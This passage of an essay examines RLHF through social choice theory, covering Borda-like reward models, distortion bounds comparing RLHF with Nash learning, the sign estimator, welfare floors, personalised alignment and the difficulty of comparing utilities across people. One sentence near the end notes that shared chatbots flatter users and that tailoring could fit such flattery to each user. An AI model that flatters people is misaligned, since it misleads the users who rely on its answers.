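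Training the chatbot on these scores can then greatly widen a narrow lead. The fitted score for A is only 0.14 higher than B's. After gentle training, a chatbot that began by giving each answer half the time would give A 53.6% of the time. If the developer instead made the score count twenty times as much relative to the penalty, the chatbot would give A about 95% of the time.

### A voting rule nobody chose

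When there are more than two answers, the reward model behaves like a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. This tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

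It also makes the result depend on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose people always choose the answer they prefer, and A beats B by 60 to 40. The developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the pool.

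A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because it has to work from features that answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that it may then rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. A model that does this violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, one of the least controversial requirements for adding up preferences.

More detailed features don't always help a reward model fit the preferences of a group. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a model with more detailed features can tell more answers apart, and so has more comparisons of this sort to reconcile.

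### How much welfare can this lose?

In the example, if people get nothing from the answer they like less, A produces 120 units and B would have produced 160. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best average utility any system could have achieved, divided by the average utility of the system the method actually trains. Here it is 160/120, or about 1.33. A method's overall distortion is its distortion for the worst possible population.

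The analysis assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. The model multiplies the difference in utility between two answers by a number β, which is larger when choices follow preferences more reliably. If people would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

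A main alternative to RLHF is Nash learning, which doesn't score individual answers. The developer trains a system so that no other system's answers would be preferred to its own in more than half of comparisons. With three possible answers, if most comparisons favor A over B, B over C, and C over A by equal margins, the system gives each answer a third of the time.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, later tightened the upper limit for RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which at β = 4.6 brings it down from about 5.5 to 4.7. With k standing for (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is close to 1 when β is large, the results are:

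| Method | Worst-case distortion | When β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many possible answers | At least kβ/2 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | At most kβ/2 | 2.34 |
| RLHF, free to move away from the starting model | At most kβ | 4.69 |
| RLHF, kept close to the starting model | Can grow exponentially with β | Can exceed 4.69 |

Nash learning guarantees people at least 43% of the best possible average, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more.

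Suppose one person in a hundred gets 1 unit of utility from answer A and none from any other answer. The other 99 get none from A and 0.0043 from each of the others. When A is compared with another answer, the first person chooses A 99% of the time, and the rest choose it slightly less than half the time. A therefore wins exactly half its comparisons, as every other answer does, so nobody can pick it out from the data. But its average utility is 0.01 per person, about 2.34 times that of any other answer.

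RLHF can do worse when people compare answers that the chatbot would rarely give. Suppose 96% of people get a utility of 0.22 from answer A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while the other 4% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two. A wins 4.6% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 4.9% because the 4% strongly prefer it, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model hardly ever gives C, and the penalty stops training from changing that, the system will learn to give B, even though B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21. Nash learning would avoid this mistake because it compares A with B directly, and A wins about 70% of those comparisons.

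This case is contrived, and a more recent paper that shares an author with the first defends the standard method. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study the same mismatch between the answers people compare and the ones the starting model gives. They conclude that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner" when developers clip the rewards, that is, cap how extreme a score can be. I read the exponential result as a warning about how developers collect comparisons. The limit of 2.34 is harder to avoid, because the information is missing from the data.

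### Trying to recover the sum

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain the loss by how standard RLHF weights different people's preferences. They prove that, when the features of the comparisons follow a normal distribution, it produces a weighted average of people's utilities, with smaller weights for people whose choices are more predictable. Relative to how much they care, people who are nearly indifferent therefore have much more influence than people who are sure.

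Their remedy changes how the developer fits the reward model. The model gets credit for each comparison in which it scores the chosen answer higher and loses credit for each one in which it doesn't, rather than being fitted to match the percentages. For any pair of answers, this amounts to following the majority.

Following the majority gives the utilitarian answer if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, so that for every person who likes A 3 units more than average, another likes it 3 units less. In the example the spread is asymmetric. People prefer B by 0.4 units on average, but the sixty are 2.4 units further towards A than that average, while the forty are 3.6 units further towards B. The sign estimator would therefore also rank A first.

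Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model the survey answers of real Americans and asked it how each person would choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Standard RLHF differed from the true average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The result is encouraging because they hadn't built symmetry into the test, but simulated people may disagree less sharply than real ones.

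Another way to recover the sum is to ask each person for more comparisons. If all hundred people compared A and B many times, sixty would choose A 88% of the time and forty would choose it 2% of the time, and we could work backwards from those rates to the 2 and the 4. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types in a population. How long people take to choose may also be evidence of how much they care.

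One argument for leaving out strength of feeling is that people could exaggerate it. If people could report it, the sixty could each claim to prefer A by 10 units and beat the forty by 600 to 160. People gain nothing by exaggerating when they can only choose one answer or the other.

### Who gains and who loses

Distortion measures average welfare, so it doesn't show who is worse off. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine each person's welfare separately in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that people later ask the same mix of questions as in training. They prove that pooled RLHF then has the same effect on each person's expected welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery randomly picks one of the people who supplied the comparisons and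 gives the answer that person chooses.

The lottery need not give everyone the same chance. Someone who has judged a thousand pairs has a far greater chance than someone who has judged ten, and people who have judged none have no chance. The company's choice of whom to ask, and how often, therefore determines how much each person's preferences count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues count a person as harmed if a system serves him worse than choosing between two answers at random. Using 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers, they found that pooled RLHF harmed some of them, as did the system with the largest total welfare. They then added floors, which let a developer maximise the total as long as nobody loses more than a set amount. Stricter floors reduced average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

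In the example, a floor reduces the total gain. Always giving B, instead of tossing a coin, gives the forty 2 more units each and the sixty 1 fewer each, for a net gain of 20. If nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, only the coin toss is allowed, and the gain disappears. If each person may lose up to half of the most they could have gained over the coin toss, the system can give B 75% of the time, for a net gain of 10.

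### What each alternative assumes

A developer who knows the utilities of both groups can combine them in several ways. The table is again based on the assumption that people get nothing from the answer they like less.

| Method | What people receive | Total | Moral assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, trained hard | A | 120 | Being widely acceptable matters more than being strongly wanted. |
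| Nash learning | A | 120 | An answer should be able to win a vote against any rival. |
| Largest sum | B | 160 | A large gain to a few can make up for smaller losses to many. |
| Largest product | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 136 | Gains matter more to people who are getting little. |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 133 | The group that is served worst comes first, whatever its size. |
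| Separate answers | A for the sixty, B for the forty | 280 | People should get what they themselves prefer. |

The "largest sum" row is the greatest happiness principle with preferences in place of pleasures. Aouad and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues both appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing a sum, though the theorem doesn't show that each person's preferences should get equal weight.

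Looking after the worst-off group differs from the priority to the worse off that some philosophers defend, because the worst-off group here is the one whose tastes in answers the chatbot serves least well. Its members could be millionaires who dislike the chatbot's humor. The rule also needs a zero point, but comparisons between answers show only differences. In the table, each group gets 1.33 units, measured from the answer it likes less. If we measure from the coin toss instead, the developer should toss the coin under this rule. The odds would be the same even if only one person preferred B.

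Giving people separate answers does best by a wide margin, and it avoids the question of whether one person's gain makes up for another's loss, since nobody has to lose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how to train a single system that treats groups of users differently, using one comparison per person. The system matches Nash learning's guarantee within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the group it served worst averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

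Coffee is a favourable case because my cup doesn't affect yours. Wojtowicz and colleagues use one dataset about who should receive a donated kidney, where we can't give each person the decision they prefer. The same is true of whether a chatbot should help a user write a threatening letter, because the letter also affects the person who receives it. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each person may narrow what people read and confirm what they already think. Developers have also had trouble with flattery in shared models, and tailoring could fit that flattery more closely to each user.

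### Where the unit comes from

All these methods need to compare one person's utility with another's, and none has solved Jevons's problem of how to do it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score for A that is 2 units above the score for B means only that someone chooses A about 88% of the time. The model therefore treats people who choose equally consistently as if they cared equally. But a man who always prefers distances in kilometres may hardly care at all, while a woman deciding whether she wants a frank answer about her illness may care enormously and still choose differently from one day to the next. Edgeworth's smallest noticeable step had the same weakness.

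Setting limits on utility doesn't solve this. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) scale every person's preferences to the same overall size, which they say can be seen as giving everyone equal influence. Without some such limit, one person with an enormous preference could make the distortion arbitrarily large. The scaling excludes Nozick's utility monster by assumption, but it would also shrink the preferences of anyone who really did have more at stake.

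None of these methods measures happiness either. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a lump on his neck can wait until after his holiday. He may prefer the answer that it probably can, and he will choose within a minute of reading it. How happy he is a year later depends on what the lump turns out to be. Often the person comparing the answers is someone the company pays to do so, not the person who asked. A developer could bring the distortion down to 1 and still know nothing about how anyone felt afterwards. To find out, the company would have to ask the users later, and it would then have the same difficulties as the happiness surveys.
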